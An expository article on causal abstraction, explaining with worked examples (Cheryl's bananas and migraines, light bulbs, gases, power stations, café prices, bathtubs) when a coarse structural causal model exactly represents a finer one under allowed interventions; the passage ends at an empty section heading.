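# Causal abstraction: when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a finer one

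## Causal models, interventions and two levels of description

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a causal model with few variables can stand in for a more detailed causal model of the same system. A physicist, for example, can describe a gas by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a political scientist can follow individual voters or voting blocs. The theory makes precise whether two such descriptions agree about what happens when someone intervenes on the system. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues proposed a general definition of this agreement in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Beckers and Halpern found that definition too permissive and developed a series of stricter ones in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018).

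Causal abstraction is relevant to AI safety because a proof about an AI system applies to the model used in the proof, and that model is always coarser than the world. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would base such proofs on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so they need some reason to think that conclusions from the coarse model remain true in a finer one.

### A model with three variables

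A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that compute some of them from others. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) divides the variables into endogenous and exogenous ones. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, for which the model has no equations, only a probability distribution.

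The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot feel. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and tends to give her a migraine. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Let K, B and M stand for having the deficiency, eating a banana and getting a migraine, each 1 if it happens and 0 if not. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1.

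The encyclopedia gives only the probabilities. These equations reproduce them:

- K = U_K
- B = K if U_B = 0, and 1 − K if U_B = 1
- M = K if U_M = 0, and 1 − K if U_M = 1

The three exogenous variables, U_K, U_B and U_M, are independent. U_K equals 1 with probability 0.2, and U_B and U_M each equal 1 with probability 0.1. One can think of U_B as everything else that affects breakfast, such as an empty fruit bowl on a day when Cheryl would otherwise have grabbed a banana.

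A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. This model has three of these, the U's, and eight possible contexts. No variable in the model causes itself, even indirectly, so the equations give K, B and M one possible value each in any context. All the randomness in the model is uncertainty about which context holds.

An intervention sets chosen variables to fixed values by replacing their equations. If Cheryl's flatmate hides the bananas every morning, B = 0 replaces the equation for B, and the other two equations stay the same. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work shaped the modern theory, writes this as do(B = 0). According to the encyclopedia, a randomized drug trial is meant to do the same thing by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, in place of factors such as education and insurance that would normally influence it.

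| Context (U_K, U_B, U_M) | Probability | K, B, M undisturbed | K, B, M under do(B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.648 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.072 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.072 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.008 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.162 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.018 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.018 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.002 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

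A single row describes one kind of day, with and without the intervention. In the fifth row, for instance, Cheryl eats a banana and gets a migraine, and she would have had the migraine without the banana too. Adding up the probabilities in a column gives a distribution over outcomes. The undisturbed model has one such distribution, and do(B = 0) produces another, in which the four combinations with B = 1 have probability zero. The intervention do(K = 0), say by a potassium supplement that always works, produces a third. An ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters has one joint distribution over its variables, whereas a structural causal model, as Rubenstein and colleagues stress, has a family of them, one for each intervention.

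### Seeing and doing

Observing that Cheryl has eaten no banana is different from preventing her from eating one. In the undisturbed column, the probabilities of the four rows with B = 0 sum to 0.74, and the two of those rows that include a migraine sum to 0.09. So on days when she happens to skip the banana, her chance of a migraine is 0.09 / 0.74, or about 0.12, compared with about 0.65 on banana days. Under do(B = 0), however, it is 0.26, the same as her overall chance in the undisturbed column. The two results for B = 0 differ because skipping a banana when nobody interferes is evidence that Cheryl has no deficiency, while going without one because her flatmate hid it is not.

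A rival model reverses the first arrow, so that bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes migraines. Cheryl eats a banana with probability 0.26 for reasons outside the model. The deficiency follows with probability 0.69 if she ate one and 0.03 if she did not, and migraines depend on the deficiency as before. This model gets the physiology wrong, since bananas are a source of potassium, but with unrounded numbers it assigns every combination of K, B and M the same probability as the correct model. We therefore couldn't distinguish the two models using records of days without interventions, however many days we recorded.

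| Probability of a migraine | Correct model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| On all undisturbed days | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| On days when Cheryl happens to eat a banana | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| On days when she happens not to | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Under do(B = 1) | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Under do(B = 0) | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Under do(K = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Under the correct model, deciding to eat the banana has an expected value of −4.2 and deciding against it has an expected value of −5.2, so she should eat it. Under the rival model, the corresponding values are about −12 and −2.4. If she relied on the rival model, she would give up bananas and have just as many migraines.

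Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this case is typical and that richer data would not usually settle the matter. They distinguish three layers of questions, about what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had one acted differently. For almost all structural causal models, in the measure-theoretic sense, complete information at one layer leaves some questions at higher layers unanswered. Answering them requires something from outside the data, such as an experiment or prior knowledge about which variables affect which. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise write in *Causal Inference* that, throughout their field, reasoning about interventions requires assumptions that analyzing associations does not.

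The problem does not depend on chance either. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) give an example without it in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. In the true system, an input x drives two quantities separately, with m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2. A faulty explanation has x driving m in the same way, but m driving y through y = 1.5m + 0.5. Substituting 2x + 1 for m gives y = 3x + 2, so the explanation is right for every input. When x = 2, both versions give m = 5 and y = 8. But if we intervene to set m to 9, the true y stays at 8 while the faulty equation gives 14.

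The theory of abstraction compares models by their predictions about interventions, because a coarse model could track an economy or a neural network perfectly when nobody intervenes and still be wrong about the effect of a new policy or an edit to the network.

The rival model of Cheryl's mornings gives the correct chance of a migraine under one intervention, a supplement that removes the deficiency, so we need to specify which interventions a model must get right. Rubenstein and colleagues do this by making a list of allowed interventions part of the model. In their example, a room has a window and two light bulbs. Each bulb is on with probability 1/2, and daylight comes through the window with probability 1/2, all independently. The room is light if any of the three sources is. Someone in the room cannot reach the switch but can remove bulbs, so the allowed interventions are to do nothing,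 remove either bulb, or remove both. The chance that the room is light is 7/8 if the person does nothing, 3/4 with one bulb removed and 1/2 with both removed. The equations also allow setting a bulb to "on", but this is not on the list because nothing the person can do corresponds to it. Beckers and Halpern keep the list but interpret it more loosely, as the interventions one cares about for whatever reason.

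### Molecules and temperature

Every causal model leaves things out. The encyclopedia gives another example, a gas grill whose flame height depends on the gas and the igniter. The model omits oxygen, so its equations hold only if there is enough of it and would fail in a sealed room. Abstraction theorists make such omissions explicit by also writing down the detailed model and studying how the two relate.

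The standard example is a gas. A litre of it contains about 10²² particles. In principle, a low-level causal model could have variables for the position and velocity of every particle, and equations for how the particles interact. The high-level model has three variables (volume, temperature and pressure) and one equation, the ideal gas law, which computes pressure from the other two. Nobody can measure all the particles, but Rubenstein and colleagues point out that the high-level model would be attractive even if somebody could, because a model of 10²² particles is poorly suited to someone who only wants to know about temperature and pressure.

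A function connects the two models by mapping each low-level state to a high-level state. The literature calls it tau, though "abstraction map" is more descriptive. For temperature, tau computes the average kinetic energy of the particles. A thermometer does roughly this, which is why Rubenstein and colleagues also describe tau as a coarse measuring instrument.

Tau generally sends many low-level states to the same high-level state. In a gas of two particles with equal mass, for example, temperature depends on average kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed. A state with speeds 1 and 7 therefore has the same temperature as one with speeds 5 and 5, since 1 + 49 = 25 + 25, and the temperature alone doesn't determine which state the gas is in. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies the theory to image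 generators, notes that the coarse equations may therefore have to involve chance even where the detailed ones are deterministic. The discarded detail can still affect the outcome, and the coarse model treats that effect as random.

The same construction works for social systems. Beckers and Halpern describe a referendum with 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign may or may not run. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so the high-level model keeps only each group's total and which side won. Tau maps the 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) patterns of votes to 34³, or 39,304, combinations of group totals. The campaign can choose its advertisements but cannot set an individual vote, which the high-level model could not represent because it has no variables for individual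 votes.

Suppose somebody heats the gas and wants to know the new pressure. They could work out how heating changes the motion of the particles, run the low-level model, and apply tau to the result. Or they could raise the temperature in the high-level model and read off the pressure. If both methods give the same distribution over high-level states for every allowed intervention, one can reason in the high-level model alone. Rubenstein and colleagues hold that a sentence such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful as a causal claim only if this condition is met.

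Such agreement depends on the pair of models and the conditions, and it can fail even in textbook physics. Méloux and colleagues simulated a gas of 128 particles that attract and repel one another. They computed temperature from kinetic energy, and pressure from the particles' motions and the forces between them, then compared the results with the ideal gas law. The law works well when the gas is thin and warm. They also needed test cases in which the coarse model is wrong, and they got some by keeping tau and the law unchanged while either squeezing the particles closer together or cooling them. Both changes make the forces between particles, which the ideal gas law ignores, begin to matter.

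Whether a coarse model is faithful therefore depends on the detailed model, the coarse model, the map between them and the list of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues observe that one can fix any two of the first three and ask what the third must be like for the models to agree. For example, a physicist who trusts the particle model and has a thermometer to provide the map looks for the right coarse equations. Someone with a detailed simulation and a favourite simple theory looks for a map tau that makes them fit, if there is one.

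## Exact transformations: when both models predict the same effects

Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one if both predict the same effect for every allowed intervention, once the detailed model's variables are mapped to the coarse model's. Their definition also places two conditions on how interventions in one model correspond to interventions in the other.

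### The definition

The allowed interventions in each model have a natural order. One intervention comes before another if the second sets every variable the first sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others too. In the room with two light bulbs, removing the first bulb comes before removing both, because someone who has removed the first can then remove the second without putting anything back. Doing nothing comes before every other intervention. Removing only the first bulb and removing only the second are unordered, because neither includes the other.

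Take any allowed low-level intervention i. Under i, the low-level model gives a probability distribution over its own states, P_L(i). To get a distribution over high-level states, we add up the probabilities of all the low-level states that tau maps to the same high-level state, and we write the result as tau(P_L(i)). The high-level model makes its own prediction, P_H(k), for each of its allowed interventions k. It is an exact transformation of the low-level model if there is an intervention map, omega, from the allowed low-level interventions to the allowed high-level ones, such that:

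- tau(P_L(i)) = P_H(omega(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.
- Omega is surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention is omega(i) for at least one i.
- Omega preserves order, meaning that if i comes before j, then omega(i) comes before omega(j) or equals it.

As with the heated gas, the equation requires the two routes to a high-level prediction to agree. Omega adds an explicit translation of the intervention for the route through the high-level model.

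Suppose a coarse model of the room keeps only the number of bulbs that are on, N, and whether the room is light. For now, the person in the room can either do nothing or remove both bulbs. In the coarse model, N is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the room is light if N is at least 1 or daylight comes in. Omega maps doing nothing to doing nothing, and removing both bulbs to do(N = 0). If the person does nothing, the room is dark in the low-level model when both bulbs are off and there is no daylight, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. In the coarse model, it is dark when N = 0 and there is no daylight, which has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The other probabilities also agree, so this is an exact transformation.

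Larger models need a general proof, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives one for the models it constructs. The proof first fixes the context and shows, starting with the variables that have no causes in the model, that the two routes lead to the same high-level state. It then lets the context vary at random. Because the states agree in every context, their distributions also agree, which is all that Rubenstein and colleagues' definition requires.

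### Adding an intervention can break the match

Now suppose the person may also remove just one bulb. The low-level model, followed by tau, gives these probabilities:

| Low-level intervention | N = 0, dark | N = 0, light | N = 1, light | N = 2, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Remove both bulbs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one bulb | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

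An intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value makes that variable constant. As Rubenstein and colleagues point out, a distribution in which no high-level variable is constant can therefore come only from the high-level intervention of doing nothing. With one bulb removed, N can be 0 or 1 and the room can be light or dark, so omega would have to map this action to doing nothing. Doing nothing in the low-level model also leaves both variables uncertain, so omega would have to map it to doing nothing too. The same high-level intervention would then have to produce two different distributions. The coarse model was exact before we added this ordinary action to the list, but no equations for N and the light can make it exact now.

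A broader notion of intervention would fix this. If a coarse intervention could replace the equation for N with one that makes N equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, it would reproduce the last row of the table. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) allows general changes to a variable's mechanism, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) also extend exact transformations beyond interventions that fix values.

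Beckers and Halpern give another example from physics, in which an object has a velocity, a height and a mass, and the coarse model has only its kinetic and potential energy. The coarse model is faithful if the only allowed interventions are to do nothing or to set velocity, height and mass all at once. It stops being faithful if we also allow interventions on mass alone. An object moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre has 1 joule of kinetic energy and 19.62 joules of potential energy if we set its mass to 2 kilograms, and twice as much of both if we set it to 4. If velocity and height vary at random, setting the mass doesn't fix either energy, so both interventions would have to correspond to doing nothing in the coarse model. But the coarse model makes only one prediction for doing nothing, and that prediction can't match the effects of both interventions.

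Restoring the match can even mean removing "do nothing" from the allowed interventions. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples, which they state with abstract binary variables, can be illustrated with two sheds that each have a lamp and a floodlight that lights both. Each of the three lights is on with probability 1/2, independently. The coarse model records only which sheds are lit. Both sheds are dark with probability 1/8 if nobody interferes and 1/4 if somebody switches the floodlight off. In both cases, either shed could still be lit or dark, so both cases would have to correspond to doing nothing in the coarse model, which can't give both probabilities. One could remove this conflict by disallowing switching the floodlight off. Beckers and Halpern instead get a faithful model by allowing only interventions that include switching it off, so the coarse model describes only evenings on which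 somebody has done that.

Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their own positive results, on dropping variables, averaging them and waiting for a system to settle, have the same problem, because each would fail with a larger set of low-level interventions. Lorenz and Tull instead let omega be undefined for some low-level interventions, which has the same effect as removing them from the list. Either way, a claim that a coarse model is exact means little without the list, because exactness is easy to achieve with a short enough one. Beckers and Halpern construct completely unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other.

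### Why omega must be surjective

Suppose the coarse model of the room also allowed do(N = 2). The person can't switch bulbs on, so omega wouldn't map any low-level intervention to do(N = 2). The equation between distributions then wouldn't constrain the coarse model's prediction for do(N = 2), so the model could be badly wrong about it and still count as exact. Surjectivity prevents this by requiring every high-level intervention to have at least one low-level implementation. Rubenstein and colleagues note that if each low-level intervention is something people can physically do, each high-level one is too.

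This condition is easy to meet, since one can delete any high-level intervention that has no implementation. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* makes omega surjective by construction, because its list of high-level interventions contains exactly those that the allowed low-level interventions induce.

### Why omega must preserve order

Order preservation limits how the high-level intervention can change when we add to the low-level one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the example of a low-level intervention that sets A, B and C and corresponds to setting X and Z in the high-level model. If we also set D, the corresponding high-level intervention must still set X and Z to the same values, though it may also set another variable, Y.

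Rubenstein and colleagues do not require the converse, that omega(i) comes before omega(j) only when i comes before j, because it would prevent two low-level interventions from corresponding to the same high-level one. Every arrangement of the particles of a gas would then need its own high-level intervention, and the coarse model would be hardly any simpler.

They defend the requirement with two counterexamples. They give only the equations, but a gambler's bets can illustrate them. In the first, the gambler bets £1 on heads with one bookmaker and £1 on tails with another, on the same toss of a fair coin. The winnings from the two bets, X₁ and X₂, are each 1 or −1 and always cancel. The gambler's total income is X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃, where E₃ is random income from elsewhere. Tau keeps the net winnings, Y₁ = X₁ + X₂, and the total, Y₂ = X₃. In the coarse model, Y₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability,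 and Y₂ is Y₁ plus the other income.

| Low-level intervention | Net winnings | Coarse intervention with the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | do(Y₁ = 0) |
| Cancel the second bet | 1 or −1 | Do nothing |
| Cancel both bets | 0 | do(Y₁ = 0) |

Every distribution matches and omega is surjective, but the coarse model represents a gambler whom nobody has interfered with as one whose winnings somebody has forced to zero. Omega does not preserve order, because doing nothing comes before canceling the second bet in the fine model, but omega maps the first to do(Y₁ = 0) and the second to doing nothing, and do(Y₁ = 0) does not come before doing nothing.

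Order preservation and surjectivity together guarantee that omega maps doing nothing to doing nothing, provided both models allow it. Surjectivity means that omega maps some low-level intervention i to doing nothing in the coarse model. Doing nothing in the low-level model comes before i or equals it, so omega must map it to a coarse intervention that comes before doing nothing or equals it, and the only such intervention is doing nothing itself. This argument doesn't apply to the two sheds because their low-level list leaves out doing nothing.

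The second counterexample is aimed at the proposal to drop order preservation and require only that omega map doing nothing to doing nothing. The gambler now has a guaranteed payment of £1, X₁ = 1, in place of the first bet. The second bet still wins or loses £1, so the net amount Y₁ is 2 or 0 when nobody interferes. The coarse model gives Y₁ this distribution, and omega maps doing nothing to doing nothing. Canceling the bet leaves exactly £1, so it corresponds to do(Y₁ = 1), and canceling both the bet and the payment corresponds to do(Y₁ = 0). Again, every distribution matches.

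Suppose the gambler has already canceled the bet. The gambler can then give up the payment too without undoing the cancellation. In the coarse model, however, canceling the bet fixes Y₁ at 1 and giving up the payment requires it to be 0, so someone reasoning in that model would wrongly conclude that the second action requires undoing the first.

Each prediction in this example is correct individually, so how much the failure matters depends on the model's use. It doesn't affect someone choosing once between complete policies, but it would mislead someone planning a sequence of actions who works out at each stage which further actions are still possible. Lorenz and Tull, who describe exact transformations as perhaps the first and weakest notion of abstraction in the literature, leave order preservation out of their version. This omission matters for planning because the coarse variable in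 the example is a sum, and people often change the parts of a sum one at a time.

### The consistency theorem

Rubenstein and colleagues state the benefit of order preservation as a theorem about a diagram. For the referendum campaign with two advertisements, the top row of the diagram has three distributions over individual votes: with no intervention, with the first advertisement running, and with both running. An arrow from one distribution to the next means that the campaign can move from the first to the second by adding an intervention, without undoing an earlier one. The bottom row has the corresponding three distributions over group totals and the result of the vote. Tau maps each distribution in the top row to the one below it.

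The theorem is that the diagram commutes for any exact transformation and any two allowed low-level interventions i and j, where i comes before j. This means that intervening and then moving down gives the same distribution as moving down and then intervening. The campaign can therefore work out the effect of adding the second advertisement using only group totals.

By the definition of an exact transformation, tau(P_L(i)) = P_H(omega(i)) and tau(P_L(j)) = P_H(omega(j)), so tau leads to the right distributions in the bottom row. We must also show that the bottom row has an arrow from P_H(omega(i)) to P_H(omega(j)). By definition, this arrow exists if omega(i) comes before or equals omega(j), which order preservation guarantees. The arrow is missing in the second gambler example.

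Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that the high-level variables are then causes in their own right, not merely functions of the "truly" causal variables underneath. The theorem supports this only for the allowed interventions, and its proof adds little to what the definition assumes.

### Simplifying in several steps

If model B is an exact transformation of A, and C is an exact transformation of B, then C is an exact transformation of A. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this by composing the two abstraction maps and composing the two intervention maps. For any allowed intervention i in A, the first abstraction map turns A's distribution under i into B's distribution under the corresponding intervention, and the second turns that into C's. The composed intervention map is surjective and order-preserving because both of its parts are.

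For example, we could simplify the room again by replacing N with a variable that records only whether at least one bulb is on. With the original two actions, removing both bulbs corresponds to do(N = 0) after the first step and to setting the new variable to "no" after the second. The probability that the room is light is still 7/8 if the person does nothing and 1/2 if they remove both bulbs. The argument requires B to have the same allowed interventions in both steps. If the second step is exact only for some of them, C is guaranteed to match A only for the low-level interventions that correspond to those.

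Rischel and Weichwald explain in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* why chaining matters in practice. Specialists often simplify different parts of a large model at different times, and they want to compare each new version with the previous one instead of going back to the original. Exact transformations allow this, but whether approximate ones do depends on how one measures the error. Rubenstein and colleagues also use chaining to prove that one can drop many variables from a model, since they then only need to prove it for a single variable.

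## Dropping variables, averaging them and waiting for equilibrium

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications can produce exact transformations: dropping variables from a model, replacing groups of variables with their averages, and keeping only the state that a changing system eventually settles into. Each simplification has its own conditions on the low-level equations and the allowed interventions.

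### Dropping variables

The easiest variable to drop is one without children, meaning that it directly affects no other variable in the model. In the model of Cheryl's mornings, neither eating a banana (B) nor getting a migraine (M) appears in another variable's equation. Deleting the equation for B therefore leaves the distribution of M and the potassium deficiency (K) unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that any variable without children can be dropped, even if people can intervene on it. Omega deletes every mention of the dropped variable, so do(B = 0) becomes doing nothing and do(B = 0, K = 0) becomes do(K = 0). The predictions stay correct because stopping Cheryl from eating a banana affects neither her potassium nor her migraines.

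Their second theorem covers variables that do have children. One can drop such a variable from a model without cycles if no allowed intervention sets it. The method is to find each equation that mentions the variable and substitute the expression that computes it. Dropping K, for example, gives:

- B = U_K if U_B = 0, and 1 − U_K if U_B = 1
- M = U_K if U_M = 0, and 1 − U_K if U_M = 1

The new model has no arrow between B and M, but U_K now appears in both equations. We can combine the exogenous variables in each equation into a single noise term, so that B = N_B and M = N_M. Each noise term equals 1 with probability 0.26. Both equal 1 with probability 0.17, more than twice the 0.07 we would get if they were independent.

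Much of the literature requires different variables to have independent noise terms. Rubenstein and colleagues allow dependent noise, because removing a common cause generally makes its children's noise terms dependent, and the theorem would be false if independence were required. With independent noise, the model without K would give Cheryl a 0.26 chance of a migraine on banana days instead of 0.65. Adding an arrow from B to M could restore the 0.65, but the model would then wrongly predict that hiding the bananas prevents migraines.

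The model without K is exact as long as people can only set B and M. Suppose they can also take the potassium supplement, do(K = 0), which lowers Cheryl's chances of a banana and of a migraine to 0.1 each. Like removing one of the two light bulbs, this action would have to correspond to doing nothing in the coarse model, which predicts 0.26 for each. So before dropping a variable that has children, we need to know or test whether any action under consideration affects it, including actions that an AI system might find for itself.

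Exact transformations can be chained, so one can apply the two theorems repeatedly. A researcher interested in a few variables of a large system can ignore their downstream effects, skip the intermediate steps between them and treat upstream causes as noise. The order can matter, because a variable that people can set can't be dropped until all its children have been.

Substitution is harder in a model with cycles, because the dropped variable may depend on the variable whose equation we are rewriting. If X = 0.5Y + 1 and Y = X + 2, dropping X gives Y = 0.5Y + 3, which has Y on both sides. We can solve this to get Y = 6, but if the first equation were X = Y + 1, we would get Y = Y + 3, which has no solution. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives conditions under which we can still drop variables from cyclic models.

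### Averaging variables

Suppose that two power stations emit W₁ and W₂ units of smoke a day, which drifts to two towns. The towns' pollution levels are:

- Z₁ = W₁ + 0.5W₂ + F₁
- Z₂ = W₁ + 1.5W₂ + F₂

F₁ and F₂ are pollution from other sources. A regulator would like a model with only mean emissions and mean pollution. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such a model exists, for any number n of inputs and m of outputs, if every column of the matrix of effects has the same sum, a. Here the rows of the matrix are (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). The first column gives the first station's effects on the two towns, and the second column gives the second station's. Both columns sum to 2, so a unit of smoke adds the same total pollution whichever station emits it.

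To find the coarse equation, we add up the pollution in all the towns. Station j contributes a × W_j to this total, so the stations together contribute a times the sum of the W's, which is a × n × (mean of W). Dividing by the number of towns gives:

mean of Z = (an/m) × (mean of W) + mean of F

The coefficient for the two stations is 2 × 2 / 2 = 2. Rubenstein and colleagues print the general formula as a/m in both the theorem and the proof, which is correct only if there is a single input. Beckers and Halpern restate the result with the coefficient an/m.

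We can check this by setting the emissions to (1, 3) and then to (4, 0), ignoring other sources of pollution. Both settings have a mean of 2. The first gives the towns 2.5 and 5.5 units of pollution, and the second gives them 4 each, so mean pollution is 4 both times, as the coarse equation predicts. Using a/m as the coefficient would have given 2.

Now suppose the wind changes and blows more of the second station's smoke out to sea, so the second row of the matrix becomes (1, 0.5). The columns then sum to 2 and 1.

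| Emissions | Mean emissions | Mean pollution, original wind | Mean pollution, new wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4, 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With the new wind, the same mean emissions can lead to mean pollution of either 2.5 or 4, so no coarse equation can determine mean pollution from mean emissions alone.

Besides equal column sums, the theorem requires that people either do nothing or set all the inputs, all the outputs or both. They may not set just one input. If the regulator shuts only the first station and the second station's emissions vary from day to day, mean emissions still vary, so the closure does not fix their value. It would have to correspond to doing nothing in the coarse model, but it changes the distribution of both averages.

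The same issue arises with weighted sums. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, consider quantities such as education, GDP and calorie intake, which researchers often treat as single causes although they have many parts. In a linear model, if each part's effect is proportional to its weight in the sum, a given change in the total has the same effect however the parts change. They regard this as a rather strong assumption. For schooling and wages, it would mean that extra time in kindergarten affects wages as much as the same extra time in high school. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) treats the linear case more generally and characterizes how the low-level coefficients and tau together determine the high-level coefficients.

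Allowing fewer interventions relaxes the requirement of equal effects. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) studies averages over geographic zones, where each unit in a zone has its own input and output. If people can change the inputs in any way, setting the average input has a definite effect on the average output only if every unit responds equally strongly. If they can only raise or lower all the inputs by the same amount, the effect is always definite and equals the weighted average of the units' responses. In Huang's example, a zone has two units, and the first responds with strength 2 while the second doesn't respond at all. Lowering the average input by 1 lowers the average output by 1 if both inputs fall equally, by 2 if only the first input falls and by 0 if only the second does.

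With the new wind, raising both stations' emissions by 1 always raises mean pollution by 1.5, so the regulator can predict the change. But predicting the resulting level also requires knowing each station's starting emissions. Mean emissions rise from 2 to 3 whether the stations start at (1, 3) or (4, 0), but mean pollution rises from 2.5 to 4 in the first case and from 4 to 5.5 in the second. An exact transformation has to get the level right, including on days when nobody intervenes and emissions are whatever they happen to be.

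In the averaging theorem, all the influence runs from the W's to the Z's. If some runs the other way, the direction of causation between the averages can be ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which X₁ influences Y₁, and Y₂ influences X₂. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that changing the average of the X's changes the average of the Y's, but not the reverse, while someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. The paper concludes that the causal direction between such averages depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

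### Waiting for equilibrium

The third simplification removes time. The low-level model has n quantities that change in steps, with

x_i(t+1) = A_i1 x_1(t) + … + A_in x_n(t) + E_i

The noise E_i is random but keeps the same value at every step. Allowed interventions hold chosen quantities fixed for all time. Tau maps the system's whole history to the state it approaches in the long run.

For tau to be defined, the system must settle. Rubenstein and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the matrix A to be a contraction, which means that multiplying two states by A shrinks the distance between them to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. They show that a contraction remains one when some of the quantities are held constant, so the system settles under every allowed intervention as well. Once it has settled, x_i(t+1) equals x_i(t). Writing Y_i for this common value and solving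 the equation for it gives the coarse model:

Y_i = (sum of A_ij Y_j over all j other than i, plus E_i) / (1 − A_ii)

Suppose two cafés each set tomorrow's coffee price at £1 plus half of the other's price today. Each price depends only on earlier prices, so the low-level model has no cycles. The coarse model describes only the prices they settle at, using the equations Y₁ = 0.5Y₂ + 1 and Y₂ = 0.5Y₁ + 1, which give £2 at both cafés. If the first café permanently fixes its price at £3, the second settles at £2.50. The coarse model gives the same answer when we replace its first equation with Y₁ = 3.

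In the coarse model, each price is a cause of the other. We can't read the equations of a cyclic model like this one as a sequence of events in which causes come first. Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem lets us interpret the equations of cyclic models that arise in this way as describing where an ordinary process ends up. The cycle appears because the model omits the timing of events. This interpretation suits processes that settle quickly compared with changes in their surroundings. If the noise changed at every step, the prices would keep moving and there would be no final state for tau to return.

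An equilibrium model can be exact and still omit important events before equilibrium. Suppose x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) + 2, starting from 0. The coefficient −0.5 halves distances, so this is a contraction, and the coarse model gives Y = 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33. The first few values are 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375. If x is the pressure in a pipe that bursts above 1.5, the equilibrium pressure is safe, but the pipe bursts at the first step. The coarse model still gives the correct final pressure for the equations, which is all that tau keeps. Checking a limit that must hold at every moment requires a model that includes the path, or a separate bound on the overshoot.

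The restriction to permanent interventions matters too. If someone resets x to 0 at every even step, x will be 2 at every odd step and never settle, so the equilibrium model can't represent this intervention.

### When an intervention prevents equilibrium

A system that settles when left alone may not settle after an intervention. Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* explains a bathtub example that Herbert Simon and Yumi Iwasaki used in 1994 to study equilibrium models. Water flows in from a tap and out through a drain. In the short run, opening the tap further makes the water deeper, which raises the pressure at the bottom and makes the water drain faster, until outflow equals inflow.

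In the causal model of the bathtub at equilibrium, inflow alone determines outflow, because the two must be equal. Outflow and drain size determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth, so the arrow between depth and pressure has reversed. Enlarging the drain speeds up the outflow at first, but in the long run it only makes the water shallower.

To see why Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, suppose that 10 litres flow in each minute and that each minute's outflow is a fifth of the volume one minute earlier. The volume settles at 50 litres. But if someone plugs the drain, the tub in the model gains 10 litres a minute forever. The contraction condition rules out this system because the volume equation, V(t+1) = V(t) + 10 − outflow, has a coefficient of 1 on V(t). The coarse equation would require dividing by 1 − 1 = 0.

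*Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) studies this problem in general. Researchers often build a causal model from a system's equilibrium relationships and then use it to predict the effects of interventions. In practice, the intervention comes first, and the system then finds a new equilibrium, if it has one. Dash proves that applying the intervention before or after finding the equilibrium can give different models. In the bathtub, for example, the equilibrium model puts depth at the end of the causal chain, so it predicts that holding the depth fixed would leave the outflow equal to the inflow. In fact, the outflow would depend on the chosen depth.

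Dash also identifies a class of feedback systems that some interventions make unstable. One example is a piston supported by a gas. Normally the piston sinks until the gas pushes up hard enough to hold it. Fixing the upward force breaks this feedback, and the resulting system has no equilibrium model. Dash argues that such systems are common. If so, the contraction condition excludes many systems that people naturally describe by their equilibria, and one has to check stability separately for each intervention.

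### Groups that settle at different speeds

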